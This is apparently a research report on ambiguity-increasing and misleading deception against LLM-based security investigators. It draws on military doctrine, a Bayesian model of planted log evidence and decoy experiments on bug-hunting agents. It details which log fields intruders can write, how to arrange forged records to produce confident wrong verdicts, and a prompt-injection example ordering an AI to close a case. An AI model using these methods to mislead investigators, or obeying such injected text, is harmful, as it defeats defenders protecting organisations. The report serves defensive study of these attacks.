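# Ambiguity-increasing and misleading deception against language-model investigators

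## The two kinds of deception and how an automated investigator works

Military deception is the deliberate misrepresentation of facts to an opponent to gain an advantage. Researchers divide it into two kinds by their effect on the opponent's beliefs. Ambiguity-increasing deception makes several explanations of the situation look plausible, so that the opponent delays, spreads their effort or cannot decide. Misleading deception reduces the opponent's doubt by making one false explanation look right, and the opponent then acts on it with confidence. Researchers often call these A-type and M-type deception.

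The distinction now matters outside the military. When a company suspects that someone has broken into its computers, an automated investigator may be the first to examine the evidence. This investigator is a language model with tools that queries logs, alerts and files and reports what happened. Most of its evidence is telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that computer systems record about themselves, and an intruder can write some of it. The investigator can fail by ending with several explanations and no way to choose among them, or by confidently naming the wrong culprit. No published experiment seems to have tested both kinds of deception on the same investigator under comparable conditions, so it is still unclear which failure is easier to cause.

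### The distinction and its authors

Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, collected seven essays for a project that the Central Intelligence Agency supported. The first of them, "Propositions on Military Deception", is by Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig alone, who both taught national security affairs at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. A version followed in 1982 in a book that the two edited. (Anyone searching for it should know that War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, credits the idea to "Donald Herbig and Katherine Daniel".)

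Daniel and Herbig count a lie as deception only if someone believes it. They list three aims, each serving the next: to shape what the target believes, to influence what the target does, and to benefit from what the target does. They would judge a deception's success by that benefit, whereas commentators often call it a success as soon as the target believes the story.

An A-type deception adds to existing confusion. A staff trying to read an enemy's intentions has contradictory signs, gaps in its data and late reports, but it expects those intentions to become clearer as the enemy's preparations reveal his real operation. The A-type deceiver tries to keep the ambiguity high enough to prevent this. He needs false alternatives that are plausible and threatening enough that the target cannot ignore them, though the target does not have to believe any particular one. The target may then wait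 for more information, which gives the deceiver time, or try to cover every contingency, which leaves fewer resources for each.

An M-type deception builds up a single wrong alternative until the target concentrates his resources there and leaves the other places open. Daniel and Herbig call this the more complicated kind. They think strategic deceivers, whose plans affect whole wars or campaigns, intend it more often than the other kind because it offers the largest gain.

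Daniel and Herbig write that the effects of the two kinds of deception coexist or shade into one another in practice, though the two are easy to tell apart in theory. The label can also change depending on whether one looks at what the deceiver intended or what the target ended up believing. They therefore suggest a continuum of outcomes, from a target convinced of one false thing to a target who finds every possibility equally likely. Few real cases reach the first extreme, because a commander would have to commit everything to one forecast, and prudent commanders hold some resources back for the others.

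A deception that shifts along this line as it unfolds generally moves from misleading the target towards confusing him. If the target resists the story or puts off choosing, the deceiver has still given him one more possibility to consider, so a misleading deception that fails can still help the deceiver. Even a target who suspects a trick is not necessarily better off, since he still has to decide which of two or more accounts is true.

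Investigators can also be suspicious of the wrong evidence. Daniel and Herbig cite a survey of ten intelligence windfalls, cases in which valuable secret material fell into an opponent's hands. Five were genuine and five were plants. The recipients accepted all five plants and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as too blatant to be real. Ten cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that suspicion alone doesn't protect an investigator from being deceived.

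The continuum leaves out the case in which the target is certain and correct, and both kinds of deception move the target away from that state. Ambiguity-increasing deception lowers confidence in the true account without raising it much in any one false account, while misleading deception shifts that confidence to a single false account. This difference can be expressed exactly in a probability model.

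### Operation Bodyguard

Bodyguard was the Allied deception plan for the Normandy landings of June 1944, and it contained both kinds.

The plan as a whole presented the Germans with many possible invasions. The Allies staged threats against Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean to stop the Germans from moving troops from other fronts to the Channel coast. The Germans found some of these threats more plausible than others. Daniel and Herbig judge that together the threats forced Hitler and his generals to consider a much wider range of possibilities, and helped keep forces in Norway and the Balkans that the Germans needed more in France.

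Fortitude South, the part of the scheme that dealt with the Channel coast, aimed for the opposite effect. It presented Normandy as the preliminary to a much larger invasion at the Pas de Calais. Simulated troop concentrations in south-east England, agents' reports, rumours and bombing all supported this story. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a field manual for planners, the Allies already knew from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler and his senior advisers thought Calais the most likely site, since it offered a shorter crossing and better air cover. The Allies only had to strengthen that belief, which is generally easier than changing one. Military doctrine calls this Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general. Powerful German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after the landings.

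Daniel and Herbig place Fortitude South, immediately before the landings, perhaps three quarters of the way towards pure misdirection. Some ambiguity remained. German troops were stationed along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg, and most of the generals were still considering other sites.

The same operation therefore raised doubt about which part of Europe would be attacked and lowered it about where on the Channel the landing would come. That probably explains why later writers classify it differently. Martin (2008), in *Military Deception Reconsidered*, a master's thesis from the same school, gives Bodyguard as the model of an A-type deception. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Deception* (2012) presents it as a plan to convince the German high command that the landing would come at Calais. Both descriptions are fair once one specifies which German decision is at issue. Martin's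 comparison of the two kinds helps reconcile them, because it links A-type deception to a series of decisions and M-type to one decision or one critical piece of knowledge. It also places A-type at the higher levels of war and M-type at the lower ones, which is harder to square with Daniel and Herbig's view that strategic deceivers mostly mean to mislead.

This also applies to computer intrusions. An intruder might use the same set of records to leave the investigator unable to choose among four suspects and quite certain of the wrong hour of entry. It therefore only makes sense to call a deception A-type or M-type relative to a particular question.

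### Target, conduit and story

American military doctrine makes the same distinction under different names. The U.S. Army calls the two kinds ambiguity-increasing and ambiguity-decreasing deception, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff use "ambiguity-reducing" for what Daniel and Herbig called "misleading". Ambiguity-increasing deception is meant to cause delay, paralysis, or the dispersal of forces far from the real effort. Ambiguity-decreasing deception is meant to leave the enemy commander "especially certain and very wrong", and in the wrong place at the wrong time with the wrong equipment.

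The Army recommends ambiguity-increasing deception against decision makers who are indecisive or avoid risk, and ambiguity-decreasing deception against strong-minded ones who accept risk. It warns that ambiguity-decreasing deception is harder to plan because the planner needs comprehensive information about the enemy's processes and intelligence systems. This information may be easier to get about an automated investigator, since an intruder can often rent the same commercial model that the defender uses and test a story on it beforehand. The test would be only a rough one, because the intruder would still have to guess the defender's instructions, tools and data.

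In the doctrine, the *target* is the decision maker with the authority to make the decision the deceiver wants. A *conduit* is a gateway through which information reaches the target, such as a spy, a satellite or a newspaper. In both publications, the enemy's intelligence apparatus is normally a conduit, not the target. A later edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff publication distinguishes simple conduits, which carry data to the decision maker unfiltered, from complex ones, whose filters may change the content, add context or change when it arrives.

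The *deception story* is the account the deceiver wants the target to accept. In the 2012 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend that it read like the opponent's own intelligence estimate. They say the target should be able to believe the story, check it through several channels, find it consistent with what he knows of the deceiver's habits, and think the deceiver capable of carrying it out. They sum up the process as "See, Think, Do". For example, the Germans saw air raids, radio traffic and signs of an army that did not exist, concluded that the invasion would come at Calais, and reinforced the area with a field army.

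A checkable story takes a lot of work, as Fortitude South shows. The 5th Wireless Group, a British unit, had a transmitter that let a few people imitate a whole network of troops on exercise. Its scriptwriters first listened to real exercises, noticed that soldiers miss phrases, ask for repetitions and talk over one another, and wrote these faults into the scripts. A forged log, like a forged radio exercise, can be recognized as fake if it is too clean.

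According to the account of the unit that the Joint Chiefs of Staff reprint, the Germans had no air reconnaissance by then and relied completely on radio intercepts. "Completely" is too strong, given the agents' reports that Daniel and Herbig mention, but a target who depends heavily on sources that his opponent can feed is in a poor position. Doctrine also has a maxim about this, called Jones' dilemma after the British scientist R. V. Jones, which states that deception becomes harder as the target gains sources with which to confirm the real situation, and easier as the deceiver manipulates more of them. A source that the deceiver cannot write to or alter is an *independent channel*.

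### The investigator's working loop

Suppose a company keeps design files in cloud storage, and at 02:14 one night an engineer's account downloads 3,000 of them in a few minutes. A detection rule matches this pattern and raises an alert, which is a short record of the account name, the time, the number of files and the connection's network address. An ordinary program that surrounds the language model adds the alert to the model's input, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools.

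The model responds with a query, such as a request for everything the account did in the past 24 hours. The surrounding program runs the query against the log store and returns the result as text, usually cut off at some maximum length. This tool output joins the instructions, the alert and the model's earlier notes in one long stream of text. The model never inspects the computers directly and sees the night's events only through this text.

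The model uses the first output to form a working hypothesis, or candidate explanation of the apparent intrusion. Someone may have stolen the engineer's password, the engineer may be taking the files to a competitor, or a backup job may be running under the wrong account, in which case there is no intrusion. The next query depends on which hypothesis the model favours. If it suspects a stolen password, it will probably look for sign-ins from unfamiliar addresses and a recent password reset. If it suspects the engineer, it may check which projects the files belonged to and whether the engineer had been copying files in earlier weeks. The model's early interpretation therefore influences which evidence it collects later.

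The model repeats the loop of query, output and revised hypothesis until it treats the evidence as sufficient or uses up its budget of queries, text or time. It then either writes a report with a verdict or gives no verdict and passes the case to a human, which is called *abstention*. Some systems can also contain the damage themselves by suspending an account or disconnecting a machine from the network.

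Ambiguity-increasing deception adds plausible explanations that each take queries to check, so it would use up the query budget and make it harder to decide when to stop. Misleading deception would work best early, because a false first hypothesis also steers later queries away from the evidence that would refute it. Both effects are inferred from the design of the loop, and how strongly real systems show them has to be measured.

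Whether the investigator is the target or a conduit depends on its authority. If it may suspend accounts on its own, it is the target in the full doctrinal sense. If it only writes reports, the target is the person who reads them and acts, and the investigator is a complex conduit because it selects, condenses and interprets the information it passes on. Daniel and Herbig divide the receiving side of a deception into monitors who pick up signals, analysts who evaluate them, gatekeepers who choose what to pass to the leaders, and the leaders who decide. A single language model may do the first three jobs, in which case no one else can notice an odd signal before it reaches the leaders.

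The arrangement also has drawbacks for the deceiver, who can't be sure that a false record will have the intended effect or even reach the model. Daniel and Herbig describe five things that can happen to a false signal. It can arrive intact and work as intended, it can arrive garbled, the target can read a different meaning into it or dismiss it as worthless, or it can never arrive. The same can happen to a false log entry. For example, the model may never receive the entry because it queries a different time range or because the program cuts off the output before that point.

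### Which parts of the record an intruder can write

An outsider who can only send requests can still put text of their choosing into a company's logs, because systems record the requests they receive. The clearest example is the user-agent string, a short text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself, which systems usually don't check. Another is the username in a failed sign-in, which many systems log even if no such user exists. An outsider can also request a nonexistent file from cloud storage, and the file name they make up, called the object key, can end up in an audit log.

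| Record | Text the requester can choose | Values the recording system supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Web server log | Requested path, referring page, user-agent string | Time, status code, bytes sent |
| Failed sign-in | User name | Time, result, network address of the connection |
| Cloud storage audit log | Object key, user-agent string | Event identifier, time, account that matches the credential |
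| Domain-name lookup log | Domain name requested | Time, address of the machine that asked |
| Mail gateway log | Subject line, sender's display name | Time of receipt, address of the delivering server |

The right-hand column is more trustworthy than the middle one, but an intruder can still influence it. They cannot type an arbitrary phrase into the address field, but they can connect through a machine in another country. They cannot invent the account in an audit record, but they can use a stolen password to make the service record the victim's account. Every value in such a record is accurate, but the record is still misleading. The intruder also chooses when and how often to act, and so controls much of the pattern in the times and counts.

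Someone who gains administrator control of a machine can also delete or edit the logs stored on it, create files, and change the dates on files. They cannot alter or delete copies of the logs that the machine has already sent to a separate log server unless they break into that server as well. In the case of the 3,000 files, the log server, the badge reader at the office door, or a telephone call to the engineer could serve as an independent channel. Whether a channel is independent depends on what the intruder controls at the time, so a channel can lose its independence if the intruder later gains control of it.

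*Planted evidence* consists of records or files that an intruder creates or alters so that an investigator will draw a false inference from them. It contains no instructions to the model, unlike *prompt injection*, which is text hidden in data to instruct the model. The intruder in the example could use the user-agent string for either. Setting it to the name of the company's backup software would make the download look like a routine job, which would be planted evidence. Filling it with a sentence ordering any AI system that reads the log to close the case would be prompt injection. A model that ignored every command in its data would not follow that order, but the backup software's name could still mislead it, as it could a human analyst. A filter that searches for commands would not flag the name either.

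Planted evidence can serve either kind of deception. It increases ambiguity if a few traces point to a dishonest engineer, a few to a careless contractor and a few to a faulty backup job. Traces that all support the same wrong explanation are misleading, and if they point to a particular innocent party as the attacker, the deception is called a *false flag*.

### What counts as success

According to Daniel and Herbig, the two most common forms of deception are misleading deception that reinforces a belief the target already holds and ambiguity-increasing deception that adds to the options the target is already weighing. Historians can rarely tell how much such a deception achieved, because the target might have kept the false belief, or been confused enough, without it. This problem is much smaller with an automated investigator, because an experimenter can run the same case many times with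 and without the planted records.

The natural measure of misleading deception is the *follow rate*, the share of manipulated cases in which the investigator reaches the false verdict the deceiver wanted. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the investigator reaches the same false verdict when no one has manipulated the evidence. If an investigator wrongly blames the engineer in 20 of 100 untouched cases, and in 60 of 100 after someone plants evidence against the engineer, the planted evidence accounts for 40 of the 60 errors.

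The follow rate is a poor measure of ambiguity-increasing deception because the deceiver may not care which verdict the investigator reaches. The deceiver succeeds when the investigator abstains, spreads its verdicts over several wrong explanations, or loses hours. An evaluation that reports only the follow rate could therefore make an investigator look reliable even if it hands every difficult case to a human. Except for lost hours, all of these figures also measure only the "Think" stage of "See, Think, Do". The intruder gains at the "Do" stage, when somebody suspends the wrong account or leaves the one that should be suspended open until morning.

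## A probability model of the two deceptions, with a worked case

An intruder can use the same amount of forged evidence either to leave an investigator undecided or to make it confidently wrong. A small probability model shows how, using Bayes' rule and Shannon entropy.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In odds form, for two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence E, it reads:

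odds of H₁ against H₂ after E = odds before E × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a log entry is nine times as probable when the intruder used a stolen password as when they got in another way, it multiplies the odds of a stolen password by 9. The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. With several hypotheses, each has a weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

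Shannon entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a set of probabilities is: H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is zero when one hypothesis is certain and highest when all are equally likely (2 bits for four hypotheses). Ronald Sherwin, in his essay for Daniel and colleagues, notes that communications theorists also call it the "measure of ambiguity". Ambiguity-increasing deception raises entropy, while misleading deception lowers it and moves the probability to a false hypothesis.

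### Three planted items, spread or piled

The following case uses invented numbers. A company knows someone has broken into its network, and its automated investigator considers four entry routes: a stolen password, a flaw in the web server, a contractor's remote connection and an infected software update. The intruder used a stolen password. The investigator initially treats the four routes as equally likely, and the honest evidence favours the password by 9:1:1:1. The password then has a probability of 9/12, or 0.75, and the entropy is 1.21 bits.

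The intruder now plants three items. The investigator treats each as nine times as probable under the route it points to as under any other. If the intruder plants one item for each false route, the weights become 9:9:9:9. Every route then has a probability of 0.25, and the entropy rises to its maximum of 2 bits. If all three items point to the web server, and the investigator treats them as independent, the web server's weight becomes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. The weights are then 9:729:1:1, the web server has a probability of 0.985, and the entropy falls to 0.12 bits.

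Suppose the investigator acts against a route only when its probability reaches 0.9, and otherwise escalates the case to a human. This threshold would suit a company that loses nine times as much by acting on a wrong route as it gains by acting on the right one. An investigator with the spread items escalates, while one with the piled items shuts down the web server and the intruder keeps the password.

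The investigator would also have escalated at 0.75, the probability based on the honest evidence alone. The spread items have made it less certain but have not yet changed what it does. They matter when more evidence comes in, because they raise the amount the investigator needs.

The two arrangements differ so much because factors multiply within a route but weights only add across routes. The three false routes have a combined weight of 27 in the spread case and 731 in the piled case. In each case, the investigator would need further honest evidence worth a factor equal to that combined weight to bring the true route to a probability of 0.9.

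One intermediate arrangement puts two items on the web server and one on the contractor. The web server then has a probability of 0.81, the password and the contractor 0.09 each, and the software update 0.01. The entropy is 0.94 bits, less than before the intruder planted anything. This deception has reduced ambiguity and misled the investigator, but it has not caused the wrong action, because the investigator still escalates.

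### A record the intruder cannot alter

The investigator obtains one record from an independent channel, which favours the stolen password by a factor of 20. With no planted items, the record would raise the probability of the stolen password to 0.98, and the investigator would act correctly. With the spread items, the probability rises to 0.87, just short of the threshold. With the piled items, it reaches only 0.20, and the web server still leads at 0.80.

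| Evidence | Weights (password : web server : contractor : update) | Probability of the true route | Entropy in bits | Result at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest evidence only | 9 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.75 | 1.21 | Escalates |
| Three items spread | 9 : 9 : 9 : 9 | 0.25 | 2.00 | Escalates |
| Three items piled | 9 : 729 : 1 : 1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | Acts wrongly |
| Spread, plus independent record | 180 : 9 : 9 : 9 | 0.87 | 0.77 | Escalates |
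| Piled, plus independent record | 180 : 729 : 1 : 1 | 0.20 | 0.74 | Escalates |
| Piled but counted once, plus independent record | 180 : 9 : 1 : 1 | 0.94 | 0.37 | Acts correctly |

In the piled case, the record prevents the wrong action, but the investigator still believes the wrong account. A second independent record of the same strength would settle the spread case at a probability of 0.99. The piled case would reach only 0.83 and would need a third record.

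After the first record, the spread and piled cases have almost the same entropy, 0.77 and 0.74 bits, although one investigator is probably right and the other probably wrong. Entropy measures only the investigator's uncertainty, so any evaluation also needs the probability the investigator assigns to the true answer. In *Lying and deception in games*, the economist Joel Sobel defines behaviour as deceptive if the speaker expects it to leave the audience with beliefs farther from the truth. The spread and the piled items both meet this definition, so it does not distinguish the two kinds of deception.

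### Three items with one author

The false certainty in the piled case comes from counting the three items as independent. The exact rule for three pieces of evidence is:

P(E₁, E₂, E₃ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H, E₁) × P(E₃ | H, E₁, E₂)

If one person made all three items to support one story, the second and third are expected given the first, whichever route the intruder used. Their likelihood ratios are then close to 1, so the three items have a combined likelihood ratio of about 9 instead of 729. With the independent record included, the probability of the password route now reaches 0.94, and the investigator acts correctly.

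Without the independent record, the weights would be 9:9:1:1, and the password and the web server would each have a probability of 0.45. An investigator who noticed the common author would then have moved from certainty about the wrong route to a tie between two routes, the same shift that Daniel and Herbig saw in military cases.

The investigator doesn't have to know exactly how dependent the items are. Once the independent record is counted, the web server stays ahead only if the three items carry a combined factor above 180, equivalent to about 2.4 independent items. Even a rough discount for common authorship would therefore make the true route more probable than the web server again, though perhaps not above the threshold.

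An investigator that counts the items only once still gives their author as much credit as one honest witness. If it could tell that someone had forged them, it could ignore them and reach 0.98. A common author may be easier to discredit in the spread case, because someone who vouches for three incompatible entry routes is obviously unreliable, while three items that agree look like corroboration.

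### A preference for one account

Some investigators may give whichever account already explains the most more credit than the evidence warrants. A simple model of this squares the odds between every pair of routes. Since all the routes started with equal probability, this is equivalent to counting every piece of evidence twice.

With the independent record included, squaring raises the true route from 0.87 to 0.99 in the spread case, and the investigator acts correctly. In the piled case it raises the web server from 0.80 to 0.94, and the investigator acts wrongly after all. Squaring favors whichever route is already most likely, whether or not it is the true one. It leaves equal probabilities unchanged, so before the independent record arrives, each route in the spread case stays at 0.25.

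The habit can also help when nobody has planted evidence. Squaring the original 9:1:1:1 ratio raises the password's probability from 0.75 to 0.96, and the investigator acts correctly without waiting for more evidence. A company that tested its investigator only on cases without planted evidence might well conclude that the habit improved it.

### Where the model breaks

The model assumes that the true explanation is on the investigator's list. If the investigator had never considered a stolen password, the piled items would give the web server a probability of 0.997 and the spread items would give each of the three false routes one third, so in both cases all of the probability would be on wrong answers. Adding an entry for "something else" helps only if the investigator can estimate how probable the evidence would be under an explanation it hasn't thought of. Planted evidence can also add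 explanations to the list, and ambiguity-increasing deception may work this way more often than by evening out the probabilities of existing explanations.

The investigator must also judge whether the items are dependent without seeing who wrote them. In the example, the web server's weight is 9 if one author wrote the items and 729 if three did. An intruder who gives the items different formats, times and locations makes them look like the work of separate sources. But an investigator that always assumes one author discards real corroboration.

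Checks can be correlated as well. Suppose a sound channel always shows a certain record if the intruder used the password, and shows it one time in twenty otherwise, which gives the factor of 20. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the intruder controls the channel and would make it show this record whatever the truth, the factor falls to 1 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1), or about 7. More records from the same channel can never raise the combined factor above 10, because the doubt about the channel applies to all of them at once. Five queries to one suspect server may therefore provide less evidence than one query to each of two separate servers.

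Finally, the model does not account for time or budget. It counts an escalation as a neutral result, although the intruder may keep copying files during the hours a human takes to pick up the case. The model therefore understates what ambiguity-increasing deception can achieve.

### Types of trick and their effects

Researchers have published several formal accounts of deception, but most distinguish the two kinds differently from this report. Those written for computer security mostly treat the defender as the deceiver. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, review 24 articles and exclude deception by attackers. Zhu, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception*, describe the same two aims as this report, but with the defender trying to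 confuse attackers or mislead them into poor choices.

*Cheating* (Bell and Whaley, 1982) gives an older classification that designers of computer deception, such as Pappa and Dirie (2025), still start from. Three of its six types hide something real. Masking blends it into the background, repackaging disguises it as something else, and dazzling confuses an observer who already knows it is there. The other three show something false. Mimicking copies features of a real thing, inventing creates something new, and decoying offers an alternative that draws attention away.

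Dazzling and decoying come closest to the two kinds of deception. According to Bell and Whaley's chart, dazzling blurs a pattern and makes it less certain, while decoying supplies an alternative pattern and makes that one more certain. Their best example of dazzling is from 1944, when General Patton's Third Army moved north to relieve Bastogne. The Germans were bound to notice the radio traffic, so Patton's deception planners sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which was real. This is the spread case with five alternatives instead of four.

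The match is only partial. Bell and Whaley also count codes and ciphers as dazzling, but a cipher leaves the reader with no account rather than several plausible ones. Their examples of decoying include the quarterback in American football who shows the defence several possible plays at once, which increases ambiguity. Their types describe what the deceiver does to a thing's appearance, whereas the effect on belief depends on all the appearances together. Each of the three items planted in the worked case would count as mimicking or inventing, whether the intruder spread them out or concentrated them.

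Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, come closer to the distinction. They start from Shannon's formula for the capacity of a communication channel, C = W log₂(1 + S/N), where W is bandwidth, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. Their four types of deception are:

- Degradation, which buries the signal in noise. In its overt form the deceiver adds so much noise that the victim notices, and in its covert form the deceiver makes the signal too faint to stand out from the background.
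- Denial, which removes the victim's means of collecting information, so that W falls to zero.
- Corruption, which replaces a true message with a false one that looks very similar.
- Subversion, which changes how the victim processes information.

Overt Degradation and Denial make the victim uncertain, while the other forms produce false beliefs. Planted evidence that misleads is Corruption in this scheme, and prompt injection looks more like Subversion because it tries to change what the investigator does with its evidence. The worked case also supports the idea that removing information can act like adding noise. If the intruder erased the honest evidence and planted nothing, the weights would be 1:1:1:1, giving the same 2 bits of entropy as the spread case, and the independent record would again raise the probability of the password explanation to 0.87.

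Kopp and colleagues also discuss deceivers who flood a victim with messages. If the victim cannot cope with the volume, the flood works as Denial. Otherwise, incoherent messages work as overt Degradation and coherent ones as Corruption or Subversion. This difference between incoherent and coherent messages is almost exactly the difference between spreading and piling. Kopp and colleagues add that the outcome depends on the victim, who may judge a claim by how often it appears. The investigator that counts three items by one author as independent makes this mistake.

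They tested one type from each group in a simulation of 50 agents that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray one another. Degradation replaced a victim's memory of its last three opponents' moves with random moves. Corruption rewrote remembered betrayals as cooperation. With either type, even a few deceivers could push the population towards constant betrayal, and the deceivers' survival depended heavily on how much they lost by deceiving. The two experiments had different designs, so they don't show which type does more damage.

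"Noise" is a doubtful name for what an ambiguity-increasing deceiver produces. William Reese made this point in 1980, in his essay for Daniel and colleagues, about Roberta Wohlstetter's account of the warnings before Pearl Harbor. She used "noise" for a mass of competing signals, each readable in itself, whereas in communications theory the word means random damage to a message in transit. Methods that remove such damage do not help someone choose among readable messages that disagree. If an automated investigator used a filter that discards corrupted log entries, all three spread items would pass, because each is a well-formed record.

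### When the investigator expects deception

In the worked case, the investigator does not consider what a deceiver would want it to think, a question central to game theory. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) models an attacker who divides his forces between two places and a defender who must do the same. One place matters more, and only the attacker knows which. If the attacker sends a share x of his forces to place a, the defender sees a signal pointing to a with probability p(x) and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. The signal is noisy if p(x) is closer to one half than x is, and revealing if it is farther.

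When signals are noisy, the attacker always feints a little and keeps most of his forces for the real target. When signals are revealing, small feints achieve nothing, and a large feint used every time would also fail because the defender would learn to expect the attack at the other place. The attacker therefore randomises, sometimes committing everything to the real target and sometimes sending more than half of his forces to the false one. The defender still does best to favour the place the signal indicates, although the attacker sometimes fools him.

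*Feints* therefore explains ambiguity-increasing deception better than misleading deception. When the attacker randomises, the defender stays uncertain, and if he is indifferent to risk, the signal does not change his beliefs. The attacker can fool him on a particular day but cannot make him reliably certain of something false, because the defender knows how often the attacker feints. The model also has only two places, so it cannot represent a target who faces many alternatives.

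Hendricks and McAfee offer the Normandy landings as a case where signals are noisy and the defender splits his forces almost evenly. But the nineteen German divisions that stayed at Calais look more like commitment to a false belief than hedging. Hendricks and McAfee's results on risk agree better with the U.S. Army's advice on cautious commanders. When signals are noisy, the attacker gains more against a risk-averse defender, because he divides his forces more evenly.

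Misleading deception can succeed in such a model only if someone reasons badly. Vincent Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* starts from the same Normandy example, but in its game sending a message doesn't directly affect either side's payoff, and some players have limited reasoning ability. In many versions of the game, the rational players exploit the limited ones and are not fooled themselves. If everyone is fully rational and the two sides' interests are directly opposed, the standard result is that the receiver ignores such messages.

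An intruder can write some log fields, such as the user-agent string, with almost no effort. An investigator that accounted for this would give such a string a factor near 1, and even three of them together would barely change the odds. The factor of 9 in the worked case therefore holds only if the investigator misjudges how easily an intruder could have produced each item.

Ambiguity-increasing deception can work without such a mistake, because the target may sensibly decide to wait. Reese's essays include a game in which a target must decide whether to believe a message. The target usually does best to postpone the choice as long as there is a fair chance that the situation will become clear in time. If there is no such chance, the target has to choose at once and should expect to lose. An investigator that escalates at 0.25 also postpones the choice, and whether this helps depends on what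 the intruder can do before a human opens the case.

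## How many plausible alternatives affect an investigator

An intruder can increase ambiguity by planting so many plausible explanations that an automated investigator can't check them all. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by giving one investigator the same intrusion with different numbers of planted explanations. The evidence comes from related experiments on agents that look for software bugs, attack a web service, diagnose faults and respond to simulated incidents.

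### From planted records to an exhausted budget

Suppose, in the earlier example of the engineer's account that downloaded 3,000 files at 02:14, that the records support eight explanations about equally well. The true explanation is a stolen password, and the intruder has planted traces for the other seven, including a faulty backup job, a careless contractor and a dishonest engineer. The investigator lists all eight and starts querying the records. To check the backup job, it looks up the job's schedule, the account and machine it runs on, and what it copied on earlier nights. The results all go into the model's context, the text it can consider at one time.

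If each explanation takes 20 queries and each query returns 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the results for all eight explanations total 8 × 20 × 3,000 = 480,000 tokens. Checking only the stolen password would have produced 60,000. A context of 128,000 tokens would be full after 42 results, when the investigator had checked two explanations and just started on a third. If it checked them in random order, there would be a 2 in 8 chance that it had already checked the true one. The surrounding program would then have to drop or summarise earlier results, and might lose the one entry that distinguished two explanations. Some current models accept a million tokens and could hold all the results.

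The model reads far more than the queries return, because a simple loop sends it the whole accumulated text again at every step. Over n queries that return r tokens each, it reads

r × (1 + 2 + … + n) = r × n(n + 1) / 2 tokens.

That is 630,000 tokens for 20 queries and about 38.6 million for 160, so eight times as many queries require 61 times as much reading. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks that make models compute more, lists one of the most expensive models at $60 per million input tokens. At that price, investigating this alert with 160 queries would cost about $2,300. Most models are much cheaper, and providers often discount text the model has already processed, but the cost still grows faster than the number of queries.

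These figures assume that every explanation needs its own queries. Eight equally likely explanations have an entropy of 3 bits, and a yes-or-no question supplies at most 1 bit, so three ideal questions could settle the case. For example, asking whether the connection came from inside the office might eliminate half the list. A real investigation would take between 3 and 160 queries, and the intruder gains most from explanations that can't be ruled out several at a time. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), which covers the maintenance of agent systems, describes the same difficulty with ordinary faults. Analyzing every possible cause separately and in depth adds too much delay and computation, so the survey calls for methods that examine the causes together.

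### Four ways the investigation can end

When the investigator runs out of budget or time, it may abstain, which gives the intruder extra time before a human takes over. This delay helps an intruder who is still copying files much more than one who has finished. The human then has the same eight explanations to consider.

The investigator may instead pick an explanation arbitrarily, such as the one it examined first or in most detail. If the evidence supports all eight equally, the pick will be wrong seven times out of eight. An intruder who only wants to stay hidden benefits almost as much from an arbitrary pick as from misleading deception, but cannot choose who gets the blame and has a one in eight chance of being exposed.

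An investigator with the authority to act may also contain everything at once by suspending the engineer, cutting off the contractor and stopping the backups. This works against a thief, because it closes the true route along with the false ones. It helps an intruder who wants to disrupt the company, because the company does the damage itself. Such broad containment isn't always a mistake. The threshold of 0.9 in the worked case suited a company that loses far more from a wrong action than it gains from a right one. At a probability of only 1/8, acting is worthwhile if the gain from stopping a real intrusion is more than seven times the loss from acting against something innocent. A forced password reset would often meet this condition, while shutting down an online shop's web server often would not.

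Finally, the investigator may reach the correct answer. The deception has then only delayed the investigation and made it more expensive for the company. But if the investigator takes forty minutes instead of five, the extra 35 minutes may be enough for the intruder to copy the rest of the files.

### Whether decoys use up an agent's effort

The clearest evidence that plausible alternatives use up an agent's budget comes from bug hunting, where the agent works for the attacker and the defender plants the decoys. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first analysed 300 runs in which a model searched open-source programs for vulnerabilities. Checking a suspected bug took 11.1 times as long as thinking of it. In an average run, the agent suspected 32 bugs, started to check 24, and abandoned 63% of those checks.

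They then inserted five decoys into each of 70 test cases. Each decoy was modelled on a real past vulnerability and resembled a path from outside input to a dangerous operation, but a condition that no input could satisfy blocked the path. Five models, with up to three hours per run, found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real bugs than in the same programs without decoys. The models spent 30.6% to 51.5% of their output on the decoys, and those that spent more on them had larger drops in the number of real bugs found.

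Zhang and colleagues write the expected effort that a decoy d absorbs as a product:

E[C_d] = Pr(agent checks d) × E[C_d | agent checks d]

A decoy doesn't hinder an agent that never checks it, and barely hinders one that can rule it out at once. In a test on one model, decoys had less effect when they didn't resemble a vulnerability or when they had a condition that was easy to see through. Harmless extra code drew more output from the model than either of these weakened versions but reduced its findings least, because the model read the code without suspecting anything. The volume of code alone therefore did little damage. Adding more decoys did increase the damage, and the effect grew faster from three to five decoys than from one to three, so it showed no sign of levelling off.

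The decoys hindered the model even when it suspected them. In one run it described a path as a possible red herring, then kept returning to it and made five failed attempts to trigger the supposed bug. Given the same warning that decoys might be present, it found 37.2% fewer bugs in programs with decoys than in clean programs.

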